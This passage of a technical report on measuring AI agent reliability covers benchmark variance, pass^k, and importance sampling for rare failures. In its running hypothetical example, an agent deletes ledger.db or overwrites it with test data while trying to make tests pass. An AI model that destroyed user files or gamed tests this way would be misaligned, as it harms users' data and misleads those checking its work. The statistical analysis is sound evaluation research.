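$$1+(K-1)\rho,\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. At $\rho=1$ every run of a task ends the same way, so repeats add no information, while at $\rho=0$ a repeat adds as much as a new task.

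For agents, $\rho$ is often well below 1. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports repeated runs of many agent configurations on four tasks, including estimating the redshift of galaxies. In 42% of task-configuration pairs, some runs finished and others did not. This share ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks.

### When the tasks run out

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of jobs that an agent does through a command line, has 66 in version 4.0, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. Somebody has to write each new task, build its environment and check that its grader works. If making a task costs $c_t$ and running it once costs $c_r$, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of runs per task as

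$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}},$$

or one run if the formula gives less than one.

If an agent completes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the between-task variance is 0.4², or 0.16, and the within-task variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. If a new task costs a hundred times as much as a run, the best plan is to run each task seven or eight times.

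The table gives the standard error of this agent's score, in percentage points, under four plans. In the last column, the target is the agent's true average on the specific tasks in the test.

| Plan | Runs | Error for the population | Error for the fixed list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs each | 5,000 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
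| 5,000 tasks, 1 run each | 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Running each task ten times reduces the error in the population estimate only from 2.2 to 1.8 points. A million runs of each would still leave it at 1.8, because the remaining error comes almost entirely from the choice of tasks. That choice adds no error to an estimate for the fixed list, so ten runs of each task reduce the error there from 1.3 to 0.4 points.

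Which column matters depends on the user. For a company whose agent does the same forty jobs every night, the listed tasks are the whole population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with published questions as another such case, but argues that most benchmarks exist to measure an underlying ability, so the population is the right target. Some methods can't estimate performance on that population. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays finished agent records in different orders to find how many tasks a comparison needs. The paper notes that the method doesn't estimate performance on future tasks, because every order reuses the same record.

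Even an endless supply of tasks would leave some error if all of them came from one benchmark. A model may be good at the kind of work in one benchmark and poor at another kind, or may suit one *scaffold* (the software around the model) better than another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) works out the consequence for rankings. It defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real overall differences between models, and proves that with unlimited tasks it cannot exceed

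$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{BM}^2}{n_b}+\dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a}+\dfrac{\sigma_{BMA}^2}{n_b n_a}}.$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' overall ability. The other three variances measure how much a model's advantage depends on the benchmark, on the scaffold, and on the combination of the two, and $n_b$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of benchmarks and scaffolds. If a model's advantage varies as much between benchmarks as overall ability varies between models, and scaffolds make no difference, the ceiling is 0.5 for one benchmark and 0.8 for four. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks therefore raises the ceiling, which adding tasks to one benchmark cannot do.

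### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Most people read a benchmark score to compare it with another one. If both agents face the same tasks, a hard draw hurts both, and much of the between-task variance cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2+(\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2)/K}{N},$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance, from task to task, of the gap between the two agents' true rates. The cancellation is substantial for current models. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between the question scores of two frontier models at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular benchmarks.

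The within-task variances don't cancel, because chance affects each agent's runs independently. The case for repeats could therefore be much stronger in a comparison than for a single score, depending on the sizes of the within-task and between-task variances. Wang measured both for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions, and found that the within-task variance was typically larger.

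On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of the error from the models' own randomness. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model, and the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from randomness. With one answer per task, the runs differed by 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (versions of each model saved during training) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

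HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison of single answers needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The agent from the table can show the same effect if we compare it with a rival that has the same within-task variance of 0.09. Suppose the gap between their true rates has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks, so that $\sigma_d^2=0.01$. With one run of each of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference over the population of tasks is 1.9 points. Ten runs of each task reduce it to 0.7, and one run of each of 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.6, so here repeating a task lowers the error nearly as much as adding a new one.

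Wang's result has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, most of the variance came from the models' randomness at temperature 0.8 but from the choice of questions at 0.2, and the total was about the same. Miller had warned of this shift. If the success rates on true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then always taking the likelier answer makes every question either a sure success or a sure failure. The within-task variance vanishes, but the between-task variance, which repeated runs cannot reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang's data also cover only whether answers are correct. For a rare harmful action, the balance depends on whether a few tasks hold most of the risk, which we cannot infer from scores on maths and code.

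### What 60,000 coding runs showed

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much a single-run score varies when the agent stays the same. They tested three models with downloadable weights in two scaffolds. The models were Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger Devstral-2. The researchers wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves to be certain that none of the models had trained with it. DeepSWE-preview had trained with the other, R2E-Gym. Each of the six combinations ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times at its recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0.

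The lowest and highest of each configuration's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for instance, averaged 23.9% at its usual temperature, but one pass through the tasks gave 21.4% and another 26.4%. The standard deviation between passes was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Temperature 0 did not remove the spread, and for some agents increased it.

These figures allow a rough check on how the variance splits. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies a within-task variance of about 0.11. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had that standard deviation and an average of 34.4%, for which the total variance is 0.23. About half of the variance was therefore the agent's own randomness. (Ten passes fix a standard deviation only to within about a quarter, so the true share could be noticeably higher or lower.)

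Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the spread to runs diverging early, which temperature 0 only delays. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, temperature 0 moved the median first difference from the fifth token to the 56th, still early in a run of thousands of tokens. The researchers expect longer tasks to vary more because small differences have more time to grow, but they did not test this. They also did not study agents that summarise their own history to save space, as many commercial agents do.

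They then calculated how many passes per agent would reveal an improvement of a given size with 80% power at the 5% level:

| True improvement | Spread of 0.7 points | Spread of 1.5 points | Spread of 1.8 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The method is the same one used to tell two agents apart by their failure rates, but it uses the variance between passes instead of the variance of single runs. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a test of this assumption, though the researchers acknowledge that ten scores are too few for a demanding test.

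The calculation includes only the variation between passes over the same 500 tasks, so nine passes per agent give 80% power to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified. For coding work in general, the calculation must also include how much the improvement varies from task to task. If the variance of the improvement across tasks is 0.01, as for the two agents above, the power of nine passes drops to 67%. If it is 0.05, no number of passes over these 500 tasks will reach 80%.

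### Too few tasks on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench requires every agent on its leaderboard to run each task at least five times, but these repeats are not enough to separate most neighbours in the ranking. An independent reanalysis of the public records for version 2.0, covering 89 tasks and 52,104 runs, compared all 325 pairs of agents. It resampled whole tasks, with all their runs, to account for chance in which tasks were selected, and corrected for the large number of comparisons. About 23% of all pairs were statistically indistinguishable, as were 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%.

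The main reason was that there were too few tasks, not that results varied between runs. The intraclass correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8, so most of the variance lay between tasks. Treating all the runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

This looks at odds with the SWE-bench study, where the remedy was more runs. It also looks at odds with Wang's finding that the within-task part is usually the larger one in comparisons. But the three are compatible, as a calculation with plausible values shows. An agent that completes 65% of the tasks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65, has a within-task variance of 0.08. Let the gap between two such agents have a task-to-task variance of 0.03. The smallest difference that reaches significance over the population is then:

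| Tasks | Runs of each | Smallest significant difference |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 89 | 1 | 9.0 points |
| 89 | 5 | 5.2 points |
| 89 | unlimited | 3.6 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2.2 points |

At one run per task, the agents' randomness contributes 0.16 and the tasks only 0.03, which is the pattern Wang found. Five runs reduce the 0.16 to 0.03, so the two parts are equal and further repeats can remove little more. Bjarnason and colleagues looked at single runs on a long, fixed list of tasks, where repeats remove all the error. The Terminal-Bench reanalysis started after the first few repeats had removed most of the error they could, and its question was about tasks beyond the 89.

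The choice of target also explains why published margins can look reassuring. On the later Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which also uses five runs per task, 17 entries have margins of 1.1 to 1.7 points. For the agent in the calculation, the standard error would be 1.3 points on the fixed list of 89 tasks and 4.3 points over the population of tasks. Snorkel AI describes the margin on the current leaderboard as reflecting variation between runs. Such a margin is correct for a reader who wants to know how the agent would do on the same tasks again, but Wang calls intervals of this kind incorrect because they leave out the choice of tasks. A reader choosing an agent for other work would need margins about three times as wide.

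The reanalysis also found that changing the scaffold often shifted a model's score by more than the gap between agents a few places apart in the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5's scores varied by 15 points across four scaffolds and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 22 points across two, though Gemini 3 Pro's varied by only 4 points across four. Terminal-Bench gave the crowding of leaderboard entries into a narrow range as one reason for releasing version 3.0. Harder tasks can spread the agents out again, but with only 66 tasks in version 4.0, scores depend more on which tasks happened to be chosen than they did with 89.

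### What goes wrong in single-run rankings

The most obvious drawback is false improvements. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes, two single passes of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A developer who makes a change that has no effect and tests once has a one-in-six chance of seeing a gain of at least 2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that many papers report improvements of this size from single runs.

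Small counts make leaderboard comparisons even less reliable. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office tasks in business software, restoring the software to the same state before each run. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed four tasks (3.8%), twice as many as GPT-5.5, which completed two (1.9%). If two equally good agents had six successes between them, the split would be at least this uneven more often than not.

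Reporting only the best of several passes raises a score further. The best of five passes is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that adds 1.7 and 2.3 points. Publishing only the best of the ten passes of Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym would have raised its score from 23.9% to 26.4%. The same effect occurs without cheating: if ten equally good agents each submit one pass, the one at the top of the leaderboard will be there by luck, and its next pass will probably score lower.

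Picking the best run is legitimate when the run produces something reusable. In *SEAR* (2026), coding agents develop control programs for robots. The best of three full-length attempts scored 17 points higher than a single attempt on one robotics benchmark and 5 points higher on another. Choosing by separate validation scores instead of the final test still gave a 15-point gain on the first benchmark. The user can keep using the winning program and benefit from its higher performance, whereas a lucky pass on a benchmark doesn't help an agent with its next task.

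Single runs are worst at measuring rare failures. A single-run benchmark would record the ledger task, with its failure rate of one in 100,000, as a success 99,999 times out of 100,000. If a failure does appear on a list of 1,000 tasks, the tester can't tell whether it came from one task that fails every time or from a list on which every task fails once in 1,000 runs. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but only in the first would fixing or removing one task solve the problem. Running the failed task another ten times would usually show which case it is.

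Benchmark maintenance makes rare failures even harder to detect. Terminal-Bench drops a task as saturated when all the latest models solve it five times out of five, because the task no longer distinguishes them. This makes sense for ranking models, but five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% for any one model. Tasks that agents nearly always complete are also the ones people are most likely to hand over without checking.

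### What repeats cost

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. They ran each combination of agent and task once. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running each combination eight times would have cost about $320,000, which few university groups can pay.

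Princeton University's public leaderboard, *HAL*, lists the price of each entry. On a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort completed 72% for $464, and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 68% for $1,351. The 4-point difference is two tasks. With a within-task variance of 0.09, its standard error is 6 points even with the task list held fixed, so a single pass of each agent gives almost no evidence of which is better at these 50 tasks. Ten passes of each would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, for about $18,000 in total.

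The budget for one run per task with an expensive agent can sometimes pay for repeated runs with a cheaper one. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577, and another with GPT-5 scored 42% for $171. Nine passes of the cheaper agent would cost about as much as one pass of the other. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, where five runs per task are standard, entries cost between $134 and $2,059 in total.

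Harder tasks use even more tokens per run. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which allows an agent up to eight hours per task, the leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 used 6.5 billion and 21.6 billion tokens, respectively. If an entry consists of five runs of each of the 66 tasks, that is 20 to 65 million tokens per run, roughly 50 to 150 times as many as in the SWE-bench study. Changes to the tasks or their resources also force a rerun, so the maintainers cannot keep adding new runs to old ones. Princeton University has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

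Testers can save some money by running fewer tasks. For benchmarks with simple questions and answers, Hugging Face cites 100- to 200-fold reductions that left the ranking of models nearly unchanged. For agents, the best method it found gives a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction by keeping only tasks that earlier agents completed between 30% and 70% of the time. Those tasks distinguish agents well because their outcomes vary most. This method doesn't work for testers looking for rare failures, because it drops tasks that agents complete 99 times out of 100.

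## Requiring success every time: pass^k and consistency across runs

An average over many tasks is of limited use to someone who gives an agent the same job every day. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds wants it to get the same request right every time, however the conversation goes. On this view, a test should report the probability that the agent succeeds on all of several runs of a task.

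Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, named this probability pass^k, read as "pass hat k". Their benchmark imitates customer service at a shop (115 tasks) and an airline (50 tasks). A language model plays the customer, and the agent looks up and changes records. The grader checks that the final database matches the only correct outcome and that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. If task $i$ has failure rate $p_i$ and there are $N$ tasks, then

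$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k .$$

The same formula works for harmful actions if "success" means a run without the harm.

An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits work that is easy to check. If one of ten attempts at a program passes the tests, the programmer can keep that one and discard the other nine. Yao and colleagues point out that a customer-service agent gets only one chance with each customer. Similarly, if an agent deletes ledger.db, a successful second run doesn't bring the file back.

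The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, ran 25 tasks eight times each. In one setting, Google's Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. Anthropic's Opus completed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. Gemini leads on pass@8 by 76% to 68%, and Opus leads on pass^8 by 24% to 0%.

### Estimating pass^k

Suppose a tester runs a task $m$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed. There are $\binom{m}{k}$ ways to pick $k$ of the $m$ runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of them contain only successes. The estimate for the task is the ratio

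$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}},$$

and the average of these ratios over tasks estimates pass^k. It is unbiased, because any $k$ of the runs are themselves $k$ independent runs, which all succeed with probability $(1-p_i)^k$.

Raising each task's observed success rate to the $k$-th power overestimates pass^k on average, because lucky sets of runs raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it. For a task that succeeds 80% of the time, the true pass^8 is 16.8%, but this estimate averages 28.7% with ten runs and 22.7% with twenty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows with 20 runs per task, gives both this estimate and the unbiased one.

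Raising the average success rate over all tasks to the $k$-th power usually underestimates pass^k. In the shop tasks of τ-bench, gpt-4o succeeded on 61.2% of single runs. The eighth power of 61.2% is 2%, but the measured pass^8 was just under 25%. The 2% would be right only if every task were equally hard. gpt-4o solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and the easy tasks raise pass^8.

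### The same average can hide different risks

Two agents that each succeed on 90% of runs can have different pass^8 scores. If the first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%. If the second always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. These are the two extremes, because any agent's pass^k lies between the $k$-th power of its average success rate and the average itself.

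The difference matters even more when failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 companies each give an agent a different job 1,000 times, and the average failure rate is one in 1,000. The million runs will contain about 1,000 failures. If every job has that same failure rate, about 632 companies will have at least one failure. If one job always fails and the rest never do, all 1,000 failures will happen at a single company, which will probably notice the problem on the first day.

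Rerunning the tasks that failed distinguishes these two extremes and can also measure cases in between. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 tasks once each, sees ten failures, and reruns only those ten tasks 20 times each. If ten of the 200 reruns fail, tasks that have failed once fail again about 5% of the time. We would expect this if only about 2% of the tasks could fail and each of those failed in about 5% of runs. The reruns increase the total number of runs by only 2%.

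### Intraclass correlation as a measure of unevenness

The intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks, summarises this unevenness in one number. It follows directly from pass^k at $k=1$ and $k=2$:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{pass}^2-(\text{pass}^1)^2}{\text{pass}^1\,(1-\text{pass}^1)}.$$

The numerator is the between-task variance. If $\mu$ is the average failure rate, a task that has failed once fails again with probability $\mu+\rho(1-\mu)$. When failures are rare, this probability is close to $\rho$ unless $\rho$ is also tiny, so the reruns of the ten failed tasks also provide an estimate of the intraclass correlation from few runs.

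Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose reporting $\rho$ next to every accuracy score. Their example is two agents that are both 73% accurate, with correlations $\rho$ of 0.66 and 0.30. By the formula above, the first agent succeeds on both of two runs 66% of the time and the second 59% of the time. Mustahsan and colleagues would therefore prefer the first.

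Preferring the agent with the higher correlation between runs is a sound tiebreaker when agents are equally accurate on the same tasks, but it can mislead when accuracy differs. Researchers ran each of 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, 64 times. GPT-5 was 77% accurate with a correlation of 0.50, and GPT-4o with web search was 64% accurate with a correlation of 0.74. GPT-5 looks less dependable by correlation, but it would succeed on both of two runs 68% of the time, against 57% for GPT-4o.

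The correlation also depends on the task list. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.30 on the hardest level and 0.56 on the easiest. Yet two runs of the same question disagreed less often on the hardest level, about 9% of the time compared with about 15% on the easiest, because GPT-4o failed nearly all the hard questions, with an accuracy of 6.6%. The correlation was low on the hardest level because the questions were all similarly hard for GPT-4o, which left little between-task variance.

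Estimates from few runs come out too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues use the variance of observed task averages as the between-task variance, but with few runs much of that variance is due to chance. They recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex ones. A tester can remove most of the error without extra runs by subtracting the within-task variance, divided by the number of runs, from the between-task estimate.

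### How consistent agents are

Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 coding runs, with ten runs of every task, so pass^k can be measured directly from their data. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single run, but 15.5% on all five of five runs. When it solved a task once, it also solved it on all of the next four runs 45% of the time. For Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of tasks on a single run, this figure was 77%.

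*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models without tools on 544 simple questions, asking each question six times. The table compares two of these models with the two coding agents. The third column shows what pass^k would be if every task were equally hard.

| Model and test | Single run | If all tasks were equal | Measured pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
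| DeepSWE-preview, coding, k = 5 | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2, coding, k = 5 | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, simple questions, k = 4 | 91.2% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simple questions, k = 4 | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 97.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is almost perfectly consistent here, getting nearly the same questions right and wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues group their questions into families of four similar ones and emphasise a stricter score, which requires all four answers to each of the four questions in a family to be correct. On this score, GPT-6.2 Astra drops to 92.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 to 63.0%.

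That score penalizes consistent failure as well as inconsistency. A model that always fails one question in a family and always solves the other three gets no credit for the family, although its result on each question never changes. On average across the models, questions that a model failed all six times accounted for about half of the shortfall, and questions with mixed results accounted for the other half. The researchers also selected questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions.

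Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how agents' performance changes as tasks get longer. They ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks, in two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, average single-run success fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest.

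These results are single-run averages, so they don't show how much consistency changes with task length. Given these averages, pass^3 could be anywhere from 44% to 76% on the shortest tasks and from 14% to 52% on the longest, and these ranges overlap. Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls faster than it would if errors at each step were independent. For Qwen3 30B, they treat a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short tasks in a row, which predicts 33% success, and observe 22%. But eight of the ten models do better than the same calculation predicts, so the evidence for this claim is weak.

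### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task with observed success rate $\hat p$ is

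$$(2\hat p-1)^2,$$

averaged over tasks. It is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. With only five runs, the measure flatters erratic agents somewhat: one that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average.

The formula replaced an earlier one that gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page. Scores in the first version of the paper are likely to differ from later ones because of this change alone.

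Rabanser and colleagues measure overall reliability by combining outcome consistency with other measures, such as whether the agent takes similar steps each time, copes with rephrased instructions and can predict when it is likely to be wrong. They find that reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 agents, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

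Even so, pass^k may have improved, because the consistency score rates steady failure as highly as steady success. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent, although its pass^k for that task rises. The researchers deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, which helps show how predictable an agent is, but a user who needs success every time should look at pass^k.

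They also leave harmful actions out of the overall score, arguing that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### Choosing k and the number of runs

There is no natural value of $k$. Yao and colleagues went up to 8, Bjarnason and colleagues reported 5, and Kelly and colleagues used 4. The choice can change which agent scores higher. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task scores higher at $k=1$, and narrowly at $k=2$, than one that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, but it scores lower from $k=3$ on. Testers can avoid having to choose by publishing the number of successes for each task, which lets readers calculate pass^k for any $k$ up to the number of runs. If the agent's use is known, that can determine $k$. For example, if an agent does a job 30 times between checks by a person, $k$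 should be 30.

That would take at least 30 runs of each task, since the estimator is undefined for $k$ larger than $m$. An alternative is to assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to fewer runs. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses this method to predict pass@k, and it works the same way for pass^k. In a rough check against the coding results, a beta distribution that matches DeepSWE-preview's single-run score and pass^5 predicts a pass@5 of about 56%, while the measured value was 52.9%.

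For large $k$, though, the prediction depends on tasks that almost never fail, and a few runs reveal little about those. We would expect ten successes in ten runs both from a task that never fails and from one that fails once in 1,000 runs, but pass^1000 is 100% for the first and 37% for the second.

Even when there are enough runs to calculate pass^k, the result is noisy if $k$ is close to $m$. *AgentWorld* (2026) calculates a pass^8 of 2.2% for an example agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Nine successes would have given 20%, ten would have given 100%, and seven or fewer would have given zero. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%, so the true pass^8 could be from 0.2% to 82%. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact standard error for the closely related pass@k estimator, but it requires the true success rate. A tester who substitutes an observed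 rate of 100% gets a standard error of zero, the same problem as with the normal interval.

Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on each of 100 tasks, the standard error of its average pass^8 on those tasks is 3.0 points with 10 runs per task and 1.3 points with 32. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends between $2k$ and $4k$ runs for a stable estimate of pass@k. The same advice applies to pass^k, because swapping successes and failures turns the pass^k estimator into one minus the pass@k estimator.

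Adding more tasks doesn't help detect failures that are rare on every task. If 1,250 tasks each fail once in 100,000 runs, a test with eight runs of each will give a pass^8 of 100% nine times out of ten. The true value is 99.992%, so the result is almost exactly right, but it is little help in predicting what will happen over a million runs. For an agent to have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 runs of the ledger task without losing the file, its failure rate must be no higher than about one in 100,000. Showing this by direct sampling, at 95% confidence, takes about 300,000 runs of that task without a failure.

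## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting: importance sampling

If an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, nearly all runs in direct sampling end without a failure. In importance sampling, a tester who can modify the model alters it so that it fails often, runs the altered version (the *proposal model*), and then corrects the failure count for the alteration. The relative error of an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the tester sees. If the proposal model fails in one run in ten, a thousand of its runs might give about the same relative error as ten million runs of the original model.

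### Why the corrected count is right on average

Let $F$ be 1 for a run that ends in the failure and 0 for any other run. Let $P$ be the probability that the original model produces a run of the task and $Q$ the probability that the proposal model does. The importance weight of a run is $w=P/Q$. After $n$ runs of the proposal model, the estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(\text{run}_i)\,F(\text{run}_i).$$

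If the alteration made a failing run 1,000 times likelier, that run counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of each term is

$$\sum_{\text{runs}}Q\cdot\frac{P}{Q}\cdot F=\sum_{\text{failing runs}}P=p,$$

so the estimate is unbiased for any proposal, good or bad, that satisfies one condition. The proposal must be able to produce every failing run that the original model can produce. Software that drops unlikely tokens before each draw can break this condition without any warning, because failures that need those tokens simply never appear.

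To compute a weight, the tester needs the probability of the whole run under both models. With $\pi$ for the original model's action probabilities and $q$ for the proposal's, the environment's terms $e$ cancel, as in any comparison of two models in the same environment:

$$w=\frac{\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,\prod_t e(o_t\mid x,h_t,a_t)}{\prod_t q(a_t\mid h_t)\,\prod_t e(o_t\mid x,h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{j}\frac{\pi(\text{token}_j\mid\text{history})}{q(\text{token}_j\mid\text{history})}.$$

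The last product runs over every token the model wrote, including any reasoning the grader never reads. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell et al.) gives the same product for a conversation with a simulated user.

The best proposal produces only failing runs, each in proportion to its probability under the original model, so that $Q=P\,F/p$. Every weight then equals $p$, and a single run gives the exact answer. To build this proposal, the tester would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance of failure after that token and divide by the chance of failure just before it. But the chance of failure before the first token is $p$, as Yang and colleagues point out, so building the ideal proposal requires already knowing the answer. A good proposal can still approximate the ideal by failing often and in the same ways as the original model, in roughly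 the same proportions.

### A thousand runs in place of ten million

In a simplified ledger task, the agent loses ledger.db only if it makes two bad choices. It first decides to clear the whole folder rather than just the temporary files, which happens once in 1,000 runs. In one in 100 of those runs, it also fails to exclude ledger.db from the command. The failure rate is therefore one in 100,000.

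The tester builds a proposal that makes each bad choice with probability 0.3 and changes nothing else. It fails in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of its runs. All tokens outside the two choices have a ratio of 1, so every failing run has the weight

$$\frac{0.001}{0.3}\times\frac{0.01}{0.3}=\frac{1}{9{,}000}.$$

A thousand runs produce about 90 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 90/1,000 × 1/9,000, or one in 100,000. Since all the weights are equal, only the failure count contributes uncertainty, and the relative error is $\sqrt{0.91/90}$, or about 10%. Direct sampling needs about 10 million runs for the same precision.

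Raising the two probabilities further, to 0.9 each, would make 81% of the runs fail and reduce the estimate's relative error to 1.5%, but the tester would have to be even surer that failure depends only on these two choices.

### When the proposal misses a way to fail

Suppose the agent can also lose ledger.db by overwriting it with test data while trying to get the tests to pass. The original model does this in 2 of every 100,000 runs, so the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The tester doesn't know about this kind of failure, and the proposal, which mostly clears out folders instead, overwrites the file in only 1 of every million runs.

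In 999 of 1,000 tests of a thousand runs each, no overwriting appears. In those tests, the tester sees about 90 failures, all with the same weight, and reports a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000. The narrow interval makes the estimate look precise, even though it misses two thirds of the risk.

The estimate is still unbiased because of the one test in 1,000 that includes an overwriting run. That run has a weight of 2/100,000 divided by 1/1,000,000, or 20, and it alone raises the estimated failure rate to 2%, several hundred times the true rate. Averaged over all possible tests, this overestimate exactly offsets the usual underestimate, but someone who runs only one test will probably get an underestimate.

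Yang and colleagues split the relative variance of the estimate into two parts that show what went wrong:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the proposal's failure rate. The chi-square divergence $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the mix under the original model, and is zero if the proportions match. With deletion alone, $\chi^2=0$ and the formula gives the 10% error. With overwriting included, $\chi^2$ is about 40,000 and the true standard error is 21 times the failure rate. The tester can't detect this, because the variance estimate uses only the weights of the 90 observed failures, which are all equal.

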